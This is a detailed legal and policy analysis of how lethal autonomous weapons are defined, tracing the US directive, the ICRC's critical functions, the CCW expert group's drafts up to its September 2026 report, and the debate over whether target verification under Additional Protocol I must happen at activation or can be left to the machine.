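The best-known version is in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Sari still quoted the 2023 text as current in August 2026, so it had probably not changed by then.

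The label matters inside the Pentagon because senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, while semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The directive forbids neither kind and, as Horowitz pointed out in 2025, has never required a human in the loop. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can do that by deciding whether to launch. American policy therefore allows a missile that picks its own target if it passes the review.

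The two definitions overlap, because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what somebody intends it to do. A drone that can find tanks on its own, but that the army means to use only against tanks an operator has marked, meets both. The directive also defines "operator" narrowly, as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. In Ekelhof's example of an F-16 bombing a military compound, a validation board and a commander had picked the compound, and neither was operating a platform or weapon system. Nobody would conclude that the bombs selected it, so in practice "operator" presumably includes the people who plan an attack.

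### Why selecting and engaging

In 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began using the term "critical functions" to separate the automated functions that raise legal and ethical concerns from the rest. Modern weapons also automate navigation, flight control, communications and fault checks, and few people object to an autopilot. Switzerland took up the idea in 2018 in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which debates autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It said that "the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously" is what matters.

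Target selection is an obvious candidate because it settles who or what gets hit. If software steers a missile badly, the missile misses, but if it chooses the wrong target, the missile may work perfectly and kill the wrong people. Requiring a weapon to both select and engage targets also excludes neighbouring technologies, as Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Software that recommends targets to people is excluded because it does not engage them, as is a guided missile flying towards an aircraft that a pilot has chosen, because the missile did not select its target.

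The ICRC has changed its list of a weapon's critical functions several times. In March 2014 it listed four, "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". In April 2015 it cut them to two by using "select" broadly to cover searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Four days later, in its closing statement at the same meeting, it listed three: identifying, selecting and attacking. It returned to two in its 2017 and 2018 papers, and the 2018 paper used the word "select" to define "select". In 2025 the ICRC proposed that the GGE treat "identify" as a separate function again, which Sari notes was a reversal. In a 2026 paper, it refers to weapons that "select and engage".

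These changes make little difference for a weapon like the Harpy, which performs every function on all the lists. They matter when people and machines divide the work. At Borysivka, people found and chose the building, and the Bumblebee drone tracked and attacked it. On the 2014 list, the drone performed two of the four critical functions. On the 2015 list, tracking is only part of selecting, so it is unclear whether the drone did any of the selecting.

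States also disagree about what it means to "select" a target. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the GGE that a system like the Phalanx gun can detect targets that fit parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select a target based on its own reasoning. On this view, selecting requires something close to independent judgement. Scharre and Horowitz describe the gun as working the same way, but they treat it as a weapon that selects its own targets under supervision.

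China uses different criteria. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can evolve in ways people do not expect. A weapon has to have all five to count as unacceptable. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* observes that China's position leaves room for autonomous technologies under supervision. A drone that chose its own targets but had a working abort button would not be unacceptable by this standard, although it would be autonomous under the American definition.

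### "And" or "or"

The GGE has spent much of its time on how to join the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A hypothetical drone, the Plover, shows why. The Plover flies over an area and compares every vehicle with its target profile for tanks. It finds four matches and sends pictures of them to an operator, who taps one. The radio link then drops, and the Plover attacks that tank with nobody able to stop it. In ordinary language, the machine has identified the target, a person has selected it and the machine has engaged it.

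In its first agreed wording, from 2019, the GGE named autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" as an essential characteristic of these weapons. The Plover is autonomous if "or" means that one function is enough, but it would not be if the wording were "and", because a person selected the target. The table shows how the Plover would be classified under the drafts that Sari has traced.

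| Date | Wording | Is the Plover autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" | Yes |
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or "support" these tasks | Probably, since finding tanks supports the operator's choice |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Yes |
| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | Probably not |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | No |
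| 5 June 2026 | The same verbs, plus an exclusion for targets that people have determined | No |

If a person or a machine can perform each of the three functions, there are eight ways to divide them. The 2019 "or" covers seven, all but the one in which people perform all three functions. The November 2024 version covers three, and a plain "and" covers one. Some of the eight divisions are unlikely in practice, but the Plover's is not. It resembles that of the Harop, whose operator picks a target on video before the munition dives.

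According to the chair's summary of the first session of 2025, some delegations wanted a broad description that would leave no loopholes. Others preferred "and" because they feared that a treaty might otherwise restrict weapons that armed forces already use lawfully, such as homing missiles. The supporters of "and" cited the 2019 wording in support, but Sari points out that the word there is "or". Seven countries, including the United States, used both in draft treaty articles in 2023, with "and" in the preamble and "or" in one of the articles.

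The main worry about "and" is that a token human contribution could keep a weapon outside the definition. Suppose the Plover's operator sees one picture, has two seconds to respond and has approved all of the last 200 suggestions. The operator has technically selected the target, so the drone is still not autonomous. A manufacturer could keep almost any weapon out of a treaty by adding an approval button.

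Sari accepts the worry but argues that "or" is the wrong remedy. The November 2024 wording covers two divisions of work that a plain "and" leaves out. In the first, the Plover's, the machine finds possible targets and a person picks one. In the second, people identify the targets and the machine selects among them, as when analysts confirm ten particular tanks and a drone decides which to hit. In both cases people have determined the target or the group before the attack, so the exclusion in the June 2026 text would remove both weapons again, whichever conjunction the GGE used.

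Sari would therefore drop "identify" and return to the wording of May 2025, with selection understood to include identification. He thinks this would also deal with token approval, because nobody could take a weapon out of the definition by reserving one small function for a person. This is only partly convincing, because even with a single verb, someone must still judge how much of the selecting the operator did in those two seconds.

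### Five meanings of "identify"

The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target normally includes identifying it. Many delegations agreed. Others replied that these are separate phases of targeting and that merging them could blur the line between autonomous weapons and existing ones. At its September session, the GGE discussed defining identification as scanning the surroundings for possible targets and matching a person or object against a target profile. The December text restored "identify" but did not include the definition.

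So the GGE restored a word without agreeing on what it means. The chair had already acknowledged "multiple versions of identification" in the debate, and Sari finds five in the record. These versions lead to different conclusions even about the Harpy, which most people would consider clearly autonomous.

| Meaning of "identify" | Who does this when a Harpy attacks a radar? |
|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | The Harpy's receiver |
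| Confirm that an object is the particular target people had in mind | Nobody, since they had no particular radar in mind |
| Match an object to a target profile | The Harpy's software |
| Decide before launch what the profile should contain | People |
| Judge that a target is legally a military objective | People, for that type of radar |

If an autonomous weapon must identify, select and engage targets by itself, the Harpy meets the first requirement under two of these meanings of "identify" and fails it under the other three. Almost anything with a sensor would meet the weakest meaning, detection. The strictest would exclude every weapon now in use, unless governments are prepared to say that software makes legal judgements.

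Sari considers profile matching the dominant meaning today, and the June 2026 text makes the most sense when read that way. Yet some delegations welcomed the return of "identify" in March 2026 because it would strengthen the link with the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They seem to have had the legal meaning in mind. Taken literally, their reading would either exclude the Harpy or imply that it makes a legal judgement about each radar it hits, and they are unlikely to have wanted either.

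Separating the verbs also causes a problem for "select". If identifying covers everything one finds out about a target, selecting can only be the choice that follows. Sari points out that the law of armed conflict uses the word this way. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires that when several military objectives would give a similar advantage, the attacker select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least.

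But a Harpy may find only one radar in its search area. It matches the signal to its library and dives, without choosing that radar over another. On a strict reading, it has identified and engaged a target without selecting one, so a definition that joins the verbs with "and" would exclude it. Attacking rather than flying on is arguably also a choice, and Sari does count a positive match as approval to attack. But then selection follows automatically from identification, and it is hard to see what "select" adds to "identify". This seems a better argument for reading "select" broadly than the one about token approval.

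Sari concludes that neither function is ever fully automatic, even in an autonomous weapon, because people write the target profile and decide during planning which kinds of target to attack. A definition that required full automation would therefore cover no weapon, so the drafters had to say which human contributions count.

### One tank, a column, any tank

The GGE tried to do this in subparagraph 1A, which it added in December 2025. The first version, in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), was a single sentence under which a weapon could still count as autonomous even though a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. This kept weapons like the Harpy within the description.

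In March 2026, some delegations warned that the description might now extend to homing and fire-and-forget missiles. On 5 March, the chair added a second sentence to exclude systems when people choose the specific target or targets. By 5 June, the exclusion covered cases where those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Unlike the American definition, this wording explicitly includes planners, so the F-16's bombs are excluded.

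According to the two sentences, a weapon can be autonomous if people determine only the type of target, but not if they determine the specific target or group. The American directive makes much the same distinction in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons. In 2015 the physicist Mark Gubrud asked what counts, under that definition, as a human having selected a target or group.

Suppose an observer films a tank at a crossroads, with the number 214 on its turret, and the commander orders a drone to attack that tank. This case is easy to classify because a person has selected the specific target, even if the drone has to find it again on arrival.

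Suppose that tank 214 is one of twelve vehicles in a column. The observer has watched all twelve, and the commander orders the drone to hit any one of them. The drone chooses the vehicle, but people determined the group, so neither the directive nor subparagraph 1A counts the weapon as autonomous. Scharre classes the sensor fuzed weapon as semi-autonomous for the same reason. This classification seems right as long as the column stays together. If an ambulance joins the column after launch, the commander never determined that it was a target, but a drone that attacks large vehicles on that stretch of road may not distinguish it from the original twelve.

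In the third version, the commander orders the drone to attack any tank within an area ten kilometres by ten over the next two hours. Nobody has seen a tank there. The commander has chosen a type of target, an area and a time limit. The drone is autonomous if it finds and attacks a tank on its own.

However, the drone may receive the same kind of instruction in all three versions: a target profile, an area to search and a time limit. Its software cannot tell tank 214 from other tanks that match the profile unless it can read turret numbers. The first order is specific because somebody has seen the tank and has good reason to expect it to be the only match when the drone arrives.

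That expectation weakens quickly with time. If the tank can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, after one minute it is somewhere in a circle with a radius of half a kilometre and an area of about 0.8 square kilometres. After ten minutes the radius is five kilometres and the area about 79 square kilometres. If there is on average one other tank for every ten square kilometres, the first circle will usually contain none of them, but the second will contain about eight. The commander still intends the drone to attack tank 214, but it is now quite likely to attack another one.

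In a 2025 paper for the GGE, which Sari quotes, the United States discussed missiles that lock on to a target after launch. It said that the operator generally fires when he or she "anticipates that weapon will find" the intended target. By this test, a human has selected the target if the operator can reasonably expect the missile to hit it. The test is sensible, but it makes the classification depend on probability, and neither the American definition nor the GGE's text specifies how likely the missile must be to hit the right target. Sari notes that the weapon moves closer to being autonomous if the operator widens the search so that the missile may lock on to any member of a class.

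A weapon that can switch targets could also start a flight outside the definition and end it inside. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises types of target from images, attacks secondary targets under a policy its users set, according to the Lieber Institute. If the primary target has gone and the bomb attacks a second one that planners picked in advance, people have chosen both targets. But if the policy lets the bomb attack anything similar nearby, people have chosen only the first.

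One test of a target group is whether it can gain members after launch. A list of twelve vehicles that an observer has seen is fixed, but "any tank in the square" gains a member whenever a tank drives in. The test works well for the ambulance, because an order that allows the drone to attack newcomers is no longer limited to the group people determined. For people to remain the ones selecting the targets, the drone would need some way to tell the twelve vehicles from a thirteenth.

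Shortly before the GGE adopted its final report in September 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the term "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software, he said it means a group that the personnel have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If they set only a category and the system finds its own targets within it, the exclusion does not apply.

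This settles the third version of the order and supports the usual view of the column. But soldiers use "formation" both for a few vehicles driving together and for a brigade or division, which may have hundreds of vehicles spread over a wide area. Suppose staff identify an enemy division by name and launch drones to search for its tanks. They have determined a formation, and its membership is fixed on paper, but nobody has determined where any of the tanks are, and a drone's sensors probably can't tell them from a neighbouring division's. If the exclusion covered that attack, it would cover much of what worries people about autonomous weapons. The chair's contrast with a category suggests that the exclusion should not cover the attack, though his example doesn't rule out covering it.

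### The text after September 2026

The GGE opened its last session under its old mandate on 31 August 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, without intervention by a human operator. The group therefore kept all three verbs, joined by "and", and did not follow Sari's advice to drop "identify".

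The change from "can" to "is capable of" matters mainly because of what the chair said about it. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' intentions or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but did not adopt them. The requirement of fatal results also depends on capability. A gun for shooting down missiles would therefore fall under the description if it could also find and shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself. The Phalanx in automatic mode probably qualifies, and the Dutch ministers' fear in 2022 that a broad definition might cover the Goalkeeper looks well founded.

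Capability also changes the result for the Plover. Suppose its software could choose among the four tanks without help, but the army has switched that option off. The Plover is then capable of doing all three things, so it appears to meet the description even when an operator does the choosing. But the exclusion also appears to apply, because the operator has determined the specific target. The chair said that the paragraph and its subparagraphs form a single package, but did not say whether the description or the exclusion prevails in such a case.

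A sensible reading might depend on the type of rule. Rules on how soldiers use a weapon can follow the exclusion and treat each attack separately, but rules on making or owning weapons can't, because a drone in a warehouse has no target yet and an inspector can only assess what it is able to do. The American definitions have the same split between "can select" and "is intended to only engage", but the split has mattered less there because one department both writes and interprets the definitions.

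Sari raises a different objection in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, which limited the description to parts that a weapon needs to work. This excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair thought "operating together" meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because sensors, computers and weapons in a network can work together loosely. One sensor might supply the data on a target today and another tomorrow, so nobody could say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

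The looser wording has an advantage for a definition that depends on selection, because different parts of a network can select the target and strike it. If a computer far behind the front picks a truck and sends its coordinates straight to a simple missile, neither device both selects and engages the target, so only a definition that takes them together covers the attack. If a person has to approve the target first, however, the computer is only supporting a decision, and SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, notes that an earlier GGE draft did not cover decision-support software. The drawback of the looser wording, in Sari's view, is that states may have to review an ordinary sensor as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to such an attack.

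Governments agreed on the text but not on its purpose. Turkey stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to negotiate a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also considered the text weaker than the progress made in the talks, but a good enough basis for starting negotiations.

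On 21 November, the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva gave the experts two years to draft international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Whether the rules will be binding remains open. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

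The definition isn't final either. The chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and the GGE had recommended that the conference endorse its text without prejudice to later discussions. The chair explained "specific group of targets" in a statement at the meeting, so the drafters will have to decide whether to write that explanation into the rules and, if so, how large a formation can be.

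## Activation or verification as the deciding step

Governments can define an autonomous weapon by who selects its target, but the law of armed conflict also requires attackers to check that the target is lawful. Lawyers disagree about who makes that check, and when, if a weapon finds its own target.

One view is that verification must come before activation, because that is the last point at which a person can judge anything about the attack. The deciding step is then the commander's activation of the weapon. Another view is that verification can't be completed until there is a particular object to verify, which may be an hour after launch, when only the weapon can observe it. The deciding step is then confirming that object as a target, and a machine may do this.

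### The duty to verify a target

Both answers are interpretations of the same sentence of Additional Protocol I. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

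The word "feasible" limits the duty. The governments that negotiated the protocol rejected an absolute duty to ensure that every target is a military objective, so an attacker who did everything feasible and still hit a civilian lorry has not broken this rule. States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari reports that Norway's military manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty". A person can apply either standard without a number, but software needs a numerical threshold. An object with a 60% chance of being a missile launcher would pass the Norwegian test and probably fail the French one.

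Several people can owe the duty at once. Britain's manual applies it to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have "any discretion in the way the attack is carried out".

Sari divides the duty into four parts.

- Gathering information about the possible target and the situation around it.
- Assessing how reliable that information is.
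- Classifying the target in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective and whether any other rule protects it.
- Confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the rest of the work was about. Sari calls this "individuation".

His argument depends mostly on the need to confirm the particular object. Approving rocket launchers as a type of target doesn't show that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher rather than, in his example, an ice-cream van. He cites the words "the objectives to be attacked" and court decisions in support. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia would not infer from the kind of zone hit that the attacks were lawful, and wanted to know who or what had been the target in each incident.

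For a planned target, people can do all four parts before the weapon leaves the aircraft, as long as staff keep the target's file current and somebody matches the file to the real building before the attack.

### The SPICE-250

The Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb shows how people and a weapon can divide this work. Before the strike, its software learns what a type of target looks like. As the bomb nears the target area, it compares the image from its camera-like electro-optical sensor with what it has learned. In standard use, the pilot selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb, so a person chooses the object to hit and the bomb has to recognise it on arrival. Users decide whether the bomb may attack a secondary target instead, and its maker, Rafael, has said that a future upgrade might let the bomb choose one automatically.

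Sari assumes a more demanding use, in which a crew sends the bomb to search an area for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled guns without knowing where any of them are. The bomb detects and classifies vehicles, ranks those that qualify, tracks one and strikes it.

| Part of the duty | People, before release | The bomb, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect intelligence on the area and on both types of target | Films the area and detects vehicles |
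| Assessing reliability | Set how close a match has to be | Scores each vehicle against that level |
| Classifying in law | Decide that both types are military objectives | Applies that decision to what it finds |
| Confirming the object | Nothing, since nobody has seen the vehicle | Picks a vehicle, tracks it and checks the match again |

Suppose the bomb finds two vehicles on a farm track, a self-propelled gun and a lorry carrying a crane whose lowered boom resembles a gun barrel. The crew required a match score of at least 90. The software gives the gun 94 and the lorry 91, ranks the gun first and attacks it. If the gun had driven into a barn a minute earlier, the bomb would have hit the lorry, although the people and the software would have done the same things. A score of 91 doesn't mean a 91% chance that the vehicle is a gun unless somebody has checked such scores against known targets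 in similar conditions.

Target recognition is harder for the SPICE-250 bomb than for the Harpy. The Harpy recognises an air defence radar by its transmissions, which also make the radar worth attacking. The SPICE-250 relies on appearance, which only tends to indicate that something is a military objective. The bomb must also track the target between detection and impact so that the confirmation remains valid. Sari adds that if the software could change its own target profiles or the required level of certainty, it would partly be making the legal classification rather than applying one.

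Sari treats that classification as otherwise complete before release. This seems to overstate what planners can settle in advance, because the definition of a military objective refers to the circumstances at the time. A self-propelled gun on a plinth outside a museum matches the target profile. The crew was right that such guns are military objectives, but destroying this one would bring no military advantage, and only the bomb could detect the plinth. Part of the legal classification can therefore also remain open after launch. That supports Sari's case that activation comes too early, but it also means that more is left to the machine than his division suggests.

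### The case for activation

The fullest statement of the other answer is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. It starts from the view that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgement in context. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. These determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since an autonomous weapon by definition needs no human intervention after activation, humans can make these judgements only before activating it.

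The ICRC concludes that each time such a weapon selects and engages something, it carries out an attack that began at activation. When users activate the weapon, they must be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The paper compares this with laying a mine. A 1996 CCW protocol applies several of the rules on attacks to placing a mine, and the soldier who places one can't judge later who or what sets it off.

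It is unsettled whether an attack begins at activation. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but does not specify when they begin. SIPRI describes two ways of deciding. An attack could begin when it directly endangers a person or object, which might be when the weapon is activated, identifies a possible target or selects one. It could also begin with the act that sets everything in motion. Activation is then the closest equivalent to laying a mine, except perhaps for a weapon that is switched on far away and starts searching only on arrival. The United States told the GGE in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

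The ICRC says an attack begins at activation, partly because this fits the requirement that humans make the legal assessments. That is consistent, but it means the starting point of the attack can't serve as independent evidence for the requirement. Someone who thinks machines may make some of those assessments has little reason to accept that every attack begins at activation.

The ICRC would limit these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and restrict the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It would also allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. These limits could make it realistic to judge every possible strike. The Dutch ministers similarly said in 2016 that a commander who expects relevant changes should not use the weapon.

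The limits can greatly change the risk of error. Suppose software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and the errors are independent. If 20 civilian vehicles cross a remote area in half an hour, the chance of at least one false match is about 2%. If 2,000 cross an area near a town in nine hours, it is about 86%. A standard that covers every possible strike, taken literally, would rule out even the 2% risk. But the ICRC also writes of users being "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate, so it presumably accepts some risk of error, which the duty to do everything feasible also allows.

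### Sari's objections

In his Lieber Institute article, Sari calls activation "the wrong moment" and gives three reasons.

He first considers the line between technical tasks and legal judgement. When the SPICE-250 films a vehicle and compares it with a profile, it gathers information and assesses its reliability. Article 57 requires the attacker to do both, so these tasks are not purely technical.

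The ICRC can fairly reply that it also reserves for humans the judgement of whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. A commander who relies on radar to identify an aircraft still makes the legal judgement. In the same way, an officer could decide that a particular sensor, set to a particular threshold, is reliable enough for a particular area. The reply fails when conditions differ from what the officer expected. If smoke drifts across the area and makes the matching less reliable, the officer's judgement no longer fits the conditions, and on an unsupervised weapon only the software could detect the change.

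Sari's most important objection is that there is nothing to classify yet at activation, because the duty concerns a particular object and no one has a particular object in mind when the crew releases the bomb.

A supporter of the ICRC could answer that people can sometimes verify a whole set of objects. If a stretch of sea holds only enemy warships, approving every ship covers whichever one the weapon hits, as long as no other ship can enter the area unnoticed. This would not work on the farm track, where a crane lorry may turn up at any time. Even at sea, people who have seen and approved every ship have arguably determined a specific group of targets, which the GGE's text excludes from its description of autonomous weapons. The activation answer is therefore most convincing for attacks that may not count as autonomous.

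Sari thinks the ICRC's position conflicts with its own account of precautions. The ICRC says that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, during it, and that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. If the attack begins at activation, the whole search takes place during the attack. Something must then collect and evaluate information during the search, and Sari concludes that only the machine can do this.

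That conclusion is premature for a supervised weapon, since the ICRC wants users to be able to monitor these weapons, intervene and deactivate them. A person watching a video feed could do the collecting and evaluating. The conclusion does hold for a weapon that has lost its link or never had one. The ICRC would require such a weapon to destroy or neutralise itself once it no longer serves its purpose, but this would end the search without checking a target.

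Together, the objections imply that if humans must make every legal judgement before activation, and one necessary part of the duty can't happen until afterwards, then nobody could ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully. The ICRC does not want that result, since it proposes to ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Sari avoids it by dropping the requirement that humans make every legal judgement themselves. He argues that Article 57 obliges people to have targets verified but does not specify what tools they may use.

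The choice also affects how one reads the GGE's drafts. The June 2026 text called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a human must answer for the assessment or must carry it out. Sari considers only the first reading tenable, because he thinks the second would make every weapon covered by the text unlawful.

### Those who would keep the judgement human

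Some lawyers accept the conclusion that leads Sari to reject the argument. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, hold that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They see modern warfare as a state's use of executive power against individuals, and think it should be subject to basic principles of administrative law. The main principle is that officials must exercise proper discretion, which Lieblich and Benvenisti think automated systems can't do.

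This avoids Sari's dilemma. Most governments refuse to accept the conclusion, but that doesn't show it is wrong. A more serious objection is that applying the argument to every autonomous weapon would condemn guns that have defended ships against missiles since about 1980. The premise also fits some targets better than others. A drone that hunts soldiers plainly exercises power over individuals, but a gun that shoots down an incoming missile hits nobody if it works properly.

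Richard Moyes, whom Sari cites, takes a less drastic position. He thinks, like Sari, that the law requires a judgement about the specific military objective at the time of the attack and, like the ICRC, that a human has to make it. Together, these views imply that some weapons with automatic target recognition can be lawful, but that the weapon must refer its candidate target to a person before it strikes. The SPICE-250 on its area search would need a data link and somebody to look at the picture of the crane lorry.

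Damian Copeland's objection concerns the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt: he argues that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" in the law refer to human thinking. Sari replies that a weapon applies the presumption if it does not attack whenever a match falls below the required level. Whether that level is right is then a question about the programming, not about who applies the rule.

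Sari's reply deals with doubt that the software can measure. The crane lorry is a harder case because it scores above the threshold, so the software does not hold back. A person looking at the same picture might notice the hook and hesitate. Testing can reduce such errors, but only for objects the testers thought to include.

Another argument applies even if machines become better than people at all of this. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but doesn't require them. A soldier who sees a gun crew burying a friend may decide to wait, although an attack would be lawful. They want to preserve this capacity to show more restraint than the law requires. Their argument supports keeping a person at the final step, but it doesn't show that correct verification by a machine falls short of the duty under Article 57.

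SIPRI found governments and experts divided along similar lines. Some think the law calls for human judgement, which better technology could never replace. Others care mainly about preventing unlawful harm and treat the limits on machines as technical. A third group would keep responsibility with humans but let them rely on machines where this reduces harm.

In practice, Sari and the ICRC disagree about fewer attacks than their theories suggest. Sari accepts that the duty to do everything feasible normally requires people to check a target themselves if they can feasibly do so and would be more reliable than the machine. The ICRC says that attackers may have to choose a different weapon if it would let a person intervene, and that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse failing to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. So if a bomb with a data link was available and just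 as practical, a commander who chose one without a link couldn't justify the failure to check the target simply by saying that nobody was able to.

Sari and the ICRC disagree mainly about attacks in which no other weapon is suitable and either a human check of the target would take too long or enemy jamming would prevent it. Sari would let the machine verify the target if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC would allow the attack only if people could judge all its possible results beforehand.

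### Three designs for the time after launch

Attackers must also judge whether the attack is proportionate, and this judgement, like verification, may still have to be made after launch. Sari argues that they can't make it properly until they know what the target is and what surrounds it. He compares three ways to design a weapon for this.

The weapon can return control to a person, but it then has to send enough information for that person to judge both the target and its surroundings. A close-up of a vehicle may not be enough. Sari considers returning control operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack. That is true for a gun with seconds to stop a missile, but less convincing for a munition that can circle for hours. Some loitering munitions already let an operator inspect a target on video before the attack. Jamming is the more serious problem, because a force might want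 the weapon to find its own targets where its communications link is likely to fail.

The machine can instead make the remaining judgements itself, which preserves speed and works without a link. Present technology may be able to confirm some targets, such as a radar with a distinctive signal. Weighing civilian harm is much harder. The SPICE-250 would have to estimate who is in the farmhouse beside the gun, what losing the gun would mean for the enemy that afternoon, and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Sari reports nearly universal agreement that current AI can't make judgements of this kind.

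The remaining design makes the weapon disengage whenever an attack would require a judgement beyond its abilities. If it detects a farmhouse, it flies on, so it doesn't have to decide whether the attack would justify damaging the farmhouse. This is technically easier but makes the weapon less useful. Expected damage to civilian property must also be weighed against military advantage, so the weapon would have to spare a gun beside an empty barn as well as one beside a school. In many inhabited areas it might hardly ever attack.

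Disengaging also depends on recognition. A camera can detect a farmhouse but not the family in its cellar, and it may miss people under trees. Designers can choose which mistakes they prefer. If the weapon flies on without attacking in every unclear case, it will waste many flights but hit fewer civilians. A force that has paid for each munition may be tempted to let the weapon attack in more of these cases, and it would then be deciding how much risk civilians face long before any attack.

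A force could combine these designs in a weapon that leaves the final step to a person while its link works and breaks off the attack if the link fails. Whether armed forces would accept such a weapon depends on how often they expect to lose the link.

### What each answer means for classification

Whether an attack is lawful doesn't settle whether the weapon is autonomous. If a pilot picks out a hospital by eye and bombs it without checking what it is, the pilot has broken the duty to verify, but nobody would call the weapon autonomous. A drone that finds and hits a warship's radar on an empty sea may be both autonomous and lawful. Defining autonomy by compliance with Article 57 would also be unstable, because what the article requires depends on what is feasible. A bomb could be classified differently whenever jamming made a human check impossible, even if its software did the same thing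 on every flight.

Like the wider loop, activation can't separate autonomous weapons from others, because somebody activates or releases every weapon. The ICRC classifies weapons by the usual test of selecting and engaging targets, and uses activation only to mark the point from which it looks for human intervention. This test covers a broad group of weapons, including mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari excludes mines because they only react to whatever sets them off and don't compare possible targets. Activation is therefore more useful as the basis for a rule about what a commander must know before using a weapon than as a test of which weapons the rule covers.

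Verification can distinguish autonomous weapons from others only if one specifies which of its four parts counts. If performing any part were enough, the AMRAAM air-to-air missile would count as autonomous, since its radar gathers information about the target. Requiring all four would exclude even the Harpy, because people decide in advance that enemy radars are military objectives. That leaves confirming the particular object as the deciding part.

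"Confirmation" covers two different tasks. An AMRAAM has to reacquire the aircraft its pilot chose, while a Harpy has to establish that a previously unknown signal comes from an approved type of radar. If reacquiring a chosen target were enough to make a weapon autonomous, many homing missiles would qualify. If only the Harpy's task counts, the line falls between weapons sent against a specific target that people have determined and weapons that find their own. Sari says that the GGE's exclusion draws the boundary in the same place. Verification then gives much the same classes as selection, but it adds a legal reason for the line. When people launch a weapon that finds its own target, part of a duty that the law places on them is still unfinished.

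By this test, two of the three designs are autonomous: the weapon that makes its own judgements and the one that disengages in difficult cases, which still confirms the target itself in every attack it carries out. Disengaging may make a weapon far safer, but it doesn't change its class. A weapon that returns control to a person is not autonomous while it does so, because the person confirms the target. But token approval is a problem here too. An operator who taps "confirm" because the software has labelled the crane lorry as a self-propelled gun takes the deciding step without adding anything to the software's judgement.

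## Human approval of targets that software has chosen

An operator who taps "confirm" because software has labelled a lorry as a gun has still approved the attack. Armed forces now divide the work this way on a large scale, often with ordinary weapons. Software searches through intelligence and nominates people or places as targets, a person approves each one, and an aircraft drops a bomb on it. Under the usual definitions, this process involves no autonomous weapon, because the software applies no force and the bomb goes where people send it. The human is "in the loop" because no attack happens without a person's approval.

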